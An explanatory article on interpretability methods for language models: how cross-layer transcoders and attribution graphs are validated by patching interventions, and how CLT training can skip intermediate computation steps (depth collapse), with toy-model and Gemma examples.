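Suppose a layer-1 feature writes one unit of some concept to layer 2 and one to layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its unit because it reads the unit from layer 2. A researcher switches the feature on in a prompt where it was inactive. Adding the layer-2 decoder vector puts one unit into the residual stream, and the layer-3 MLP reads it and writes another. When the researcher also adds the layer-3 decoder vector, the stream contains three units instead of two.

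The same thing happens in reverse when the researcher removes an active feature. Subtracting the layer-2 unit also stops the layer-3 MLP from writing its own unit. Subtracting the layer-3 unit as well then leaves the stream at −1 instead of 0.

The excess grows with the number of layers. If the feature writes one unit to each of four layers, and each MLP after the first repeats what the previous layer wrote, the original model writes 1, 1, 1 and 1. Adding all four decoder vectors while the model runs produces 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total of ten units instead of four.

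Per-layer transcoders would have one feature for the unit at layer 2 and another for the unit at layer 3. Switching on the layer-2 feature adds one unit and the original layer-3 MLP adds the other, so the total is correct.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues' main solution is constrained patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the unchanged prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activations of the features.
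2. Choose an end layer $m$. For each layer $k$ up to $m$ that feature $i$ writes to, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded one:

$$\tilde{y}^{k} = y^{k} + (M-1)\, a_i\, d_i^{\,\ell \to k}$$

3. Hold the MLP outputs up to layer $m$ at these values, so that the MLPs in this range can't react to the change.
4. Let the later layers run normally on the resulting stream, but with the attention patterns still fixed at their recorded values.

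For a feature that was inactive on the prompt, the researcher picks an activation to use in place of $(M-1)\,a_i$.

In the two-unit example, an end layer of 3 gives the correct total, because each unit enters once and the layer-3 MLP can't add another. An end layer of 2 also gives two units, but the layer-3 MLP has to produce one of them. If that MLP didn't respond to the unit from layer 2, the total would be one.

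The method also discards some real effects. If a researcher changes a layer-1 feature and chooses layer 5 as the end layer, a feature at layer 3 reads the changed residual stream and may become weaker. But the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 5 are fixed, so they still include what that feature contributed before the change. The attention patterns are fixed too, so the change can't affect where the heads attend.

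### Why the end layer matters

If the end layer is too early, much of what the feature writes stays unchanged. If it is too late, the range includes the layers whose response the researcher wants to observe. If the end layer is the model's last layer, every MLP output is fixed, so the experiment can't show how any MLP responds.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through features that promote saying "A", "DA" or "DAG", which read at layer 13 or later. They therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the end layer of the patching range moved later. They attribute the decrease to the patching method, because a range that covers all the acronym features prevents those features from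 passing the change on.

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues try a range of end layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group of features matters at all, but the best result from many attempts overstates the typical effect. They call this validation "very coarse", partly for this reason. A good graph should predict the effect at any end layer.

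A test that tried to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using *circuit-tracer* and an open CLT, shows how a researcher might choose the range of layers beforehand. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. They applied these changes only at layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent. Some of the Texas features read well before layer 16, so what they write to layers before 16 stayed in the residual stream.

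### Iterative patching

Constrained patching keeps the features inside the range from reacting in a way that affects later layers. In iterative patching, the researcher recomputes these features layer by layer. After the change at one layer, the next layer's encoder reads the new residual stream and computes new feature values, so features that were inactive before can become active. The decoders turn these values into the next MLP output, and this repeats until the end of the range. The original model then runs from the resulting stream.

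Iterative patching avoids double counting because the CLT's outputs replace the MLP's own responses. It includes indirect effects within the range, but only as the CLT predicts them, which may differ from how the original model would respond. Errors can also build up, since every layer in the range adds another round of encoding and decoding. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual edges.

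*circuit-tracer* uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Draye and colleagues also use this library for the interventions in CLT-Forge, including those on whole clusters of features. The Gemma experiment above used a constrained range, so its result isn't directly comparable with one from the default method.

### Why direct edges are almost certain to pass

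Constrained patching can confirm an edge without testing the original model. In the three-layer example, feature $f$ has an edge of 3 to feature $t$, whose input is 5. Suppose a researcher removes $f$ and holds the first two MLP outputs at their new values. This subtracts $(2,0)$ from the first output and $(1,0)$ from the second, so $t$ reads $(2,2)$ instead of $(5,2)$ and its input falls to 2. The drop of 3 equals the edge weight because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. It would be 3 whatever the original MLPs do, since neither runs on the changed stream.

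When layer 1 is the end layer, the second MLP runs on the changed stream. If it writes a quarter of the first coordinate it reads, as in the earlier version of this example, it now writes 0.5 instead of 1, and the input to $t$ is 2.5. The graph predicted 2, so this version of the experiment reveals a mismatch.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, and are guaranteed to do so if the intervention range extends to the target's layer. Indirect effects are more informative. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C promotes a token. When a researcher suppresses A, B weakens almost automatically. Whether C also weakens and the token becomes less likely depends on how the original model responds to the change in B, provided that the layers in between are not held fixed. Lange and colleagues point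 out that a CLT can reconstruct every output perfectly and still lack a feature like B. The graph would then contain no such chain to test.

The addition study on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows indirect effects of this kind. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the features for "6 plus 9" and for sums ending in 5 also weakened, while those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, which supports the graph's separation of the two computations. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but this may be a coincidence, because reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

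### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how often a graph's predictions hold in general, beyond the few claims chosen for case studies. They again switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts, but this time measured the effect on each later feature instead of on the output. They compared the size of this effect, as a share of the later feature's original activation, with the pair's influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. In three graphs that they plotted in full, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

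A graph is a fairly good guide to which features will react most. The figure depends only on the ranking, so it is less informative about how much they will react. It is also less informative about whether they will become stronger or weaker, because influence and effect are both unsigned.

The patching method also guarantees some of the agreement. The researchers used constrained patching from the feature's own layer $i$ to layer $i+2$, a choice they call arbitrary. This fixes all the MLP outputs that could carry the change to targets up to layer $i+3$, so the direct edges determine how those targets respond. Only targets beyond layer $i+3$ test how the original MLPs respond. The correlation of 0.72 covers both groups of targets, and the correlation for the more distant group alone may well be lower.

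A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in both models, with attention patterns frozen in each, and compared the resulting changes in activations at every later layer. They tried random directions, the encoder vectors of features, and changes to an earlier feature. They consider changes to an earlier feature the most realistic, since the model may barely use a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions of encoder vectors.

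One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the responses point in exactly the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original model's response, predicting no response at all would give an error of 1. Two responses of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of

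$$2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

The averages therefore suggest that the replacement model gets the size of the response roughly right at this point, and that most of the error is in the response's direction.

After that, the errors compound, and the direction of the response gets gradually less accurate with each layer, by similar amounts for CLTs of all sizes. Its magnitude can be very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalization denominators are frozen, so they can't grow with the residual stream and dampen the change as they would in the original model.

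Larger CLTs therefore reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately but don't respond to changes more faithfully. If anything, the largest dictionaries did slightly worse, even on direction.

To compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders, the researchers changed a feature at layer 5 and scaled the change so that it altered the layer-6 stream by the same proportion in both designs. Cosine similarities were broadly similar. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error than CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their error grew slightly faster, so they did somewhat worse after several layers. The researchers suggest that CLTs may hold up better over several layers because paths through them are shorter, which gives errors fewer steps in which to build up. CLTs clearly led in replacement score on 18L, but they had no equally clear advantage here.

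These results can be consistent with the many case studies in which steering worked as the graph predicted, because those studies used much less demanding tests. Researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only whether other groups of features got stronger or weaker, and used the most effective end layer. A graph can pass such a test even if its prediction for a single feature ten layers later would be far off.

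### Why researchers push features below zero

Setting a feature to zero often changes the model's output very little. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to use negative multiples of the original activation instead. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical level. They describe these choices as ad hoc and suspect that their interventions capture only part of the targeted mechanism.

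This can happen in several ways. In constrained patching, what a feature writes to layers after the end layer changes only if the model itself responds to the intervention. Other features may represent nearly the same concept and keep contributing it. The part of the concept that the CLT failed to reconstruct also remains in the residual stream. Components that were inactive on the original prompt may become active and counteract the change.

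A simple calculation shows why a negative factor can compensate for the first three of these. If the changed features supply a share $s$ of a concept's total contribution, multiplying them by $M$ changes the total by a fraction $s(M-1)$. To bring the total to zero, the researcher needs

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

The factor is −1 if the share is one half, and −4 if it is one fifth. Researchers rarely know the share, so they can't tell whether a given factor removes the concept or pushes the model past zero into a state it would not normally reach.

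The right strength also varies between groups in the same graph. In the acronym example, the group that promotes saying "D" contains six features, while the "A" group contains only one and acts on the output through the "DA" group. Suppressing the "A" group had only a minor effect on the answer at a factor of −1, but a visible effect at −5. A weak effect at −1 is therefore poor evidence that a group doesn't matter.

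Interventions on per-layer transcoders also use strong factors. In Gemma 2 2B, a factor of −2 on features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English. But a weak result is harder to interpret with a cross-layer feature, because the factor may have been too small or the layer range may have left out most of the feature's writes.

Large factors also make a successful experiment harder to interpret, because any sufficiently large change to the stream can alter the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses default factors of −2 for features it suppresses and 20 for those it amplifies. It therefore includes a control that changes the same number of features in each layer, selected at random from outside all the groups that represent relevant concepts. If the random features change the answer as much as the targeted ones do, the result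 is only weak evidence about the concept.

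## When a cross-layer feature skips a step of the computation

An intervention can only test steps that appear in the graph. If a CLT has no feature for an intermediate step, the graph connects the steps on either side directly, and a researcher has no reason to look for anything in between. Lange and colleagues argue that the usual way of training CLTs favours such graphs. They call this depth collapse, because a computation that takes several steps in the model appears in the graph as a single step from early features.

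They suspected this because, after using attribution graphs heavily, they had noticed that results which looked robust with PLTs often did not replicate with CLTs. That observation is weak evidence by itself, since the failures could also arise because cross-layer features are harder to steer correctly. They therefore spent a one-week research sprint looking for the effect in a small network whose workings they knew exactly, and then in two language models.

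### Joint work and separate steps

CLTs are meant to merge work that several layers share, so a feature that writes to many layers isn't necessarily skipping a step. Ignoring attention, suppose two MLPs each read "Dallas" from the token embedding and write part of a vector for "Texas". The two layers then act like one large MLP, and a single feature that writes to both describes them correctly.

Suppose the first MLP reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and the second reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". One feature could reproduce both outputs by reading "Dallas" and writing "Texas" to the first layer and "Austin" to the second. But the graph would not show that the second MLP depended on "Texas".

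Amplification falls between these two cases. The second MLP does read what the first one wrote, but only to strengthen the same concept. The cases differ in what happens if a researcher cuts the hand-off, that is, removes the first layer's contribution from what the second MLP reads:

| Case | What the second MLP reads | If the hand-off is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | The same earlier information as the first | It still writes its part |
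| Amplification | The first MLP's version of the concept | The concept is weaker but still in the stream |
| Two-step computation | A new, intermediate concept | The final result is missing or wrong |

Lange and colleagues also propose a simpler check. If the first layer writes in a direction roughly at right angles to the second layer's output, they take this as unambiguous evidence of two steps. That seems too strong. A change of direction is a reason to suspect a separate step, but it can also occur in amplification. In the crosscoder that Anthropic trained around a single MLP, for example, the MLP often wrote an existing concept again in a quite different direction.

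### Why training can favour a shortcut

The argument that CLTs tend towards depth collapse rests on five premises, the second of which Lange and colleagues leave implicit:

1. A wide network with one hidden layer can approximate a deeper network. A CLT contains such a network, because its earliest features have decoders for every later layer.
2. A shallow approximation usually needs many more units. The sparsity penalty barely discourages this, because it depends on how many features are active on a token and not on how many exist.
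3. Some features have to be active in the first layer anyway, to reconstruct the output of the first MLP.
4. Once a feature is active, another decoder adds much less to the penalty than another active feature would.
5. The training loss contains only reconstruction error and sparsity. It gives no credit for reproducing the model's intermediate steps.

Training should therefore favor a shortcut if it reconstructs the outputs as well as the true sequence of steps and needs fewer active features. This predicts some depth collapse, but not in every computation, because a CLT may not have enough features for the shortcut, or early layers may not have the necessary information.

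### The XOR model

To test the argument, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a tiny network by hand. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is +1 for true or −1 for false. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
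$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. For all other values of $a$ and $b$, it is 0. The neuron $f$ handles the reverse case, so $e + f$ equals 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g + h$ does the same for c XOR d. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

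The network needs both steps, but a wider network could get the same answer in one. Consider a feature that reads the inputs directly:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the first four terms add up to 4, so the feature's activation is 1. Changing any input lowers the sum by at least 2, so the activation is 0 in the other 15 cases. The feature recognises one complete combination of inputs, like an entry in a lookup table. The whole expression is true for only four combinations, so four such features are enough:

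| Inputs $(a,b,c,d)$ | Active neurons in layer 0 | Lookup feature |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | $e$ and $g$ | $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ |
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | $e$ and $h$ | $\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ |
| $(-1,1,1,-1)$ | $f$ and $g$ | $\text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3)$ |
| $(-1,1,-1,1)$ | $f$ and $h$ | $\text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3)$ |

These four features add up to $i$ on all 16 inputs. A CLT can compute them at layer 0 and write their sum to the output of layer 1, so none of its features has to read $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

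Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 features. It used only eight layer-0 features. Four correspond to the four true combinations, and the other four each detect that one of the XORs is false. A single feature is active on each true input, while two or three are active on each of the other inputs and their contributions to $i$ cancel.

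The researchers also trained PLTs, which reconstructed the outputs equally well. The PLTs' layer-1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the whole expression was true, like the original neuron.

The PLTs could have taken the shortcut too, because the stream at layer 1 still contains the original inputs. But a PLT needs an active feature at layer 1 to write $i$ whichever values that feature reads, so it saves nothing by skipping the intermediate step. The difference shows up in the average number of active features over the 16 inputs, here calculated for three transcoders built by hand:

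| Transcoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table at layer 0, separate feature at layer 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table at layer 0 that also writes to layer 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lookup table has one feature for each of the 12 inputs that make at least one XOR true. Only a CLT can use the version in the last row, where the features for the four true combinations write $i$ as well as the layer-0 outputs. Those features are already active, so the CLT needs no layer-1 feature. The trained transcoders had about two active features per input in total. They probably needed more because the researchers standardised the activations, which can turn a neuron's zeros into nonzero targets.

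The original neuron and the lookup feature give different outputs if a researcher removes $e$ from the stream before layer 1. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. With $e$ removed, the original neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. The lookup feature was already active at layer 0, so it still writes 1.

The usual graph scores would not reveal the problem. A perfect reconstruction leaves no error, so the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 even though the graph leaves out half of the computation.

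### How far the toy model carries

There are only 16 possible inputs, so a CLT with 32 features per layer has more than enough room for a complete lookup table. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be impossible in larger problems, which would force a transcoder to learn the steps.

The table grows quickly as the same function takes more pairs of inputs. To check that all of $m$ XORs are true, the two-step circuit needs $2m + 1$ neurons, while a table with one feature for each true combination needs $2^m$ features. For fifteen pairs, that is 31 neurons compared with 32,768 features, which would fill a layer of the CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base. A combination also has to appear often enough in training for the CLT to learn a feature for it. Depth collapse should therefore be most likely where a few combinations account for most cases, as in text that appears many times in the training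 data.

Attention also limits depth collapse in a language model. The toy network has all four inputs in one vector from the start, whereas the relevant words in a text are usually at different token positions. A CLT can skip steps between two attention transfers, but an early feature at the final token can't use information that later heads have yet to copy there. Lange and colleagues did not examine attention layers.

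Another objection is that a fair test should use inputs from outside the training set. A reader commenting on the work suggested giving the toy model values other than +1 and −1, then comparing the CLT's output with the original model's. In this reader's view, a wrong circuit matters only to the extent that it predicts the wrong behaviour on new inputs.

On new inputs, the four handwritten lookup features still add up to exactly $i$ as long as $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ all lie between −1 and 1. With $a = 0.9$, $b = -0.9$, $c = 0.8$ and $d = -0.8$, for example, the original network and the lookup features both give 0.4. They disagree only outside this range. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but all four lookup features are 0. The trained CLT may fail on less extreme inputs, because its features have learned thresholds and partly cancel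 each other.

A test can therefore miss a skipped step even if it covers infinitely many new inputs. One of the researchers made a similar point in reply, that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still work differently, so faithfulness is a stronger requirement than good generalisation. The difference also matters in practice because the two versions of the XOR circuit respond differently when someone removes $e$.

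Another reader argued that a one-layer CLT could be faithful here because a single MLP can compute the whole function. But a CLT is supposed to explain how this particular network computes the function, and this network uses two layers.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuit in real language models, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their argument. CLTs should have more active features in early layers than PLTs, and early features should account for more of the output in CLT attribution graphs than in PLT ones.

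For the first prediction, they trained both designs on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each had about 10,000 features per layer and trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The researchers adjusted the sparsity penalty so that 12 to 15 features per layer were active on average. They trained the PLTs for all layers together, with one combined loss, so that separate training could not explain any difference between the designs.

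In the CLT, layer 0 had far more active features than later layers, often over three times as many, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had a similar number at every layer. GPT-2's activations therefore don't require this imbalance, which appears only when features can write to later layers.

The result confirms the prediction, but harmlessly merging amplification chains into early features would have the same effect. The imbalance shows that early features produce much of the transcoder's output at later layers, but not how much of that output comes from skipping steps.

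The imbalance also looks different in a deeper model. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked in layer 16 with both JumpReLU and Cross-Layer TopK, so the choice of activation function doesn't explain why the peak is so much later than in GPT-2.

For the second prediction, Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They used an open CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski and per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. From all the positive edges in a graph, they calculated the share that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

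$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{25} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$. For the PLTs, this share rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. For the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly everything came from layers 0 and 1.

The size of this experiment is unclear. Lange and colleagues describe 60 prompts, divided equally between memorised text, prompts written by hand and random sentences from the internet, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 45. Both numbers can be divided equally into three groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

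The cross-layer design should again produce some early concentration. An edge from a layer-0 feature to the output includes everything the feature writes to all 26 layers, whereas PLTs would spread the same contribution over features in many layers. The two sets of transcoders also come from different developers, so the comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2. Even so, merging copies of a concept is unlikely to explain why almost nothing is left for the other 24 layers.

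Other experiments on the same model suggest that middle and late features can still matter. In the Dallas test from the previous section, changing the CLT's Texas features changed Gemma's answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a route through Texas in a Gemma graph, alongside shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. In a graph made with a CLT, such a shortcut may exist in the model or may result from depth collapse. The Texas intervention shows that the longer route is real, but not how much of the direct route is real.

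*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides more evidence by editing a fact stored in Gemma 2 2B. It used MEMIT, which makes small changes to MLP weights, so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. It then built attribution graphs for the original and edited models with the same unchanged CLT, also by Hanna and Piotrowski. In the edited model, features for Paris in layers 18 and 20 disappeared, and a feature that responds to phrases like "in Rome, Italy" appeared in layer 20.

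MEMIT changed only layers 3 to 10, and the prompt stayed the same, so the features in layers 0 to 2 had the same activations before and after the edit. The late features must therefore have responded to what the edited MLPs wrote. If the CLT could only look up answers from early features, these late features could not have changed.

In further tests on 24 edits, Friedman and Song changed groups of the features they had identified in the original model. At the best settings for each group, changing the top 5 percent raised the score of the new answer by about 10 logits, compared with about 6 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. The CLT therefore has features beyond the first layers that can affect the answer. But this doesn't mean it has a feature for every intermediate step, and Friedman and Song list possible depth collapse as a limitation of their method.

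### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The most detailed example from a language model involves the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in many code repositories. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the text or also uses its general knowledge of language.

With PLTs, they found two groups of features in late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together, the two groups single out "sell".

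In the PLT graph, the verb features receive input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal contexts. A larger set of features that recognises "and/or" and the licensing context activates the "sell" group. This group also receives some direct input from words typical of the licence. On this account, the model's general language circuits are active as usual, and a few memorised connections correct their prediction.

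The CLT graph also contains a "sell" feature and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to layers 0 and 1, where features either identify single tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the general verb features. Judging by this graph, the model has memorised the passage and uses almost no general circuitry.

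To check whether the verb features are general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the prompts with verb lists and in none of the others. When the researchers multiplied the features' activations by −0.7 on the licence text, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence they had made up, the same intervention shifted the predictions to forms like "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

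The activation test is good evidence that the features detect something more general than one licence, although they missed nearly half of the lists. The steering test is weaker than it looks. The two steered features are in layers 22 and 25. Layer 25 is the model's last, so anything a feature writes there goes directly into the final scores for each token. If a feature's decoder vector promotes present-tense verbs, reversing it will suppress them, whether or not the model normally relies on that feature to choose "sell".

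Neither test settles which graph is right about the licence. The late MLPs might read intermediate results about grammar and context from the residual stream, as in the PLT graph, or they might read early information about the exact words, which is still in the stream at layer 22. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT may be correct here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs.

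One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, since the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. But the error nodes in a graph can help distinguish the two explanations. If the CLT simply lacks a verb feature, that feature's contribution to late MLP outputs should appear in the error nodes, whereas the error nodes should be small if early features have taken over the contribution. Lange and colleagues don't report the size of the error nodes on this prompt.

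They also mention that their CLTs did badly on memorised sequences. This unexplained result complicates the memorisation account, because those sequences should have been the easiest cases for a lookup table.

The work has since appeared in the programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Its abstract still calls the evidence from language models "preliminary".

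### Per-layer transcoders can memorise too

Lange and colleagues note that earlier work had found unfaithful PLTs as well, so PLTs are not a reliable standard for resolving the disagreement about the licence. Olah (2025) gives a simple example in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

The model in this example computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

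$$|x_k| = \text{ReLU}(x_k) + \text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer. It learned almost exactly these neurons when trained on varied random inputs. He then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, account for 5 percent of the training data. This time the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ as a whole and writes the complete answer for it. The features for the first three coordinates changed so that they stayed inactive on $p$.

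Sparsity explains the change, because the memorised version needs one active feature for $p$ instead of the three that the original mechanism needs. The original model treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model has not. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and how strongly training favours sparsity.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has less freedom than a CLT to depart from the model's computation, because each layer has to reproduce the next state of the residual stream from the current one. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. But a PLT can still replace a general rule with a memorised case within a single layer.

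Olah's result suggests that the CLT's account of the MIT licence could come from repeated training data as well as from depth collapse. Training sets contain many copies of texts like this licence, and a feature for exactly the commas in its list of verbs looks like a memorised case. Repetition also pushes PLTs to memorise, yet they learned general verb features. This makes it somewhat less likely that those features are artefacts of the PLTs, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to predict "sell".

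### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training but had not systematically tested any of them. They favour a penalty that sums decoder norms, so that a feature that writes to both layers of the XOR model would incur about the same penalty as two separate features. This would remove the shortcut's advantage without giving the true circuit one, so other details of training would determine which one the CLT learns. Hansen informally tried such a penalty and found that it barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers, but one can't tell from that distribution whether the CLTs recovered more intermediate steps.

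Training could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers. But some layers may contribute little, and Lange and colleagues warn that such a penalty might force the CLT to learn spurious features for them. Per-Layer TopK fixes the same number of active features for every layer, but nobody has tested whether a CLT trained this way skips fewer steps.

Limiting each feature to a window of a few layers would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the number of decoder weights. The licence shortcut requires a feature in layer 0 of Gemma to write directly to layer 22, which a window of five layers would prevent. Such a window would not have helped in the XOR model, where the shortcut spans only two neighbouring layers. A CLT could also carry a memorised answer past the limit through a chain of features, each writing within its own window. Lange and colleagues see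 windows as a pragmatic measure that might prevent the worst cases.

A more direct approach is to reward features for following the model's internal state. Lange and colleagues suggest a loss that favours features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons in the same layer. That would work in the XOR model, where each neuron has a clear meaning. In a language model, the loss could make features resemble the polysemantic neurons that transcoders are supposed to replace.

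Olah's remedy, called Jacobian matching, avoids this problem because it compares responses, not individual units. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. The additional loss is the squared difference between the Jacobians of the original MLP and the transcoder:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

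Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so training multiplies both matrices by the same random vectors and compares the results. In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three affected coordinates remained slightly distorted.

The same loss, applied to each layer of a CLT, should detect the XOR shortcut. On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, a small increase in $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$ raises $i$ by the same amount, so the original layer has four derivatives of 1. In a CLT with no active layer-1 features, the reconstruction of layer 1 doesn't respond to the layer-1 stream, so all four derivatives are 0. The loss is 4 on this input, and a copy of the original neuron would reduce it to 0.

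No published CLT appears to have been trained with this loss. A strict version would have the serious drawback of pushing the CLT towards a separate feature for every layer of an amplification chain. Each MLP in such a chain also responds to what the previous layers wrote, and a single cross-layer feature for the whole chain leaves out these responses. Even the Copenhagen features, one of the best examples of useful merging, might split up again. Lange and colleagues suspect that merging persistent concepts and preserving intermediate steps may be "fundamentally in tension" in current CLTs.

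Olah gives two further reasons for caution. A transcoder can learn barely active features with large weights, which change its derivatives without changing much else. And if a model stores many concepts in the same neurons, its Jacobian contains interference between those concepts that a good transcoder should not copy.

Researchers can check an existing CLT for skipped steps without retraining it. Lange and colleagues recommend comparing its graphs and its active features per layer with those of PLTs. A particularly strong warning sign is a layer where the neurons are clearly active but the CLT has no active features.

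The most direct test of whether the layers work jointly or in sequence is to block what the earlier layer passes to the later one, as in the XOR example. The researcher has to remove only the suspected intermediate concept, and only from the later MLP's input, because switching off a whole neuron or MLP would damage the output in either case. If removing the concept makes the final result disappear, the later MLP depends on that concept. If the concept is also new, rather than an earlier copy of the result, the computation has two steps.

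This requires knowing the direction of the intermediate concept in the residual stream. A CLT that has skipped the step can't supply that direction, so it has to come from another source, such as a PLT. In the licence example, a researcher could remove the features for legal and software contexts from the input to the layer-22 MLP and check whether the MLP still promotes present-tense verbs. Lange and colleagues cut the hand-off in their toy model, but report no such test for Gemma.
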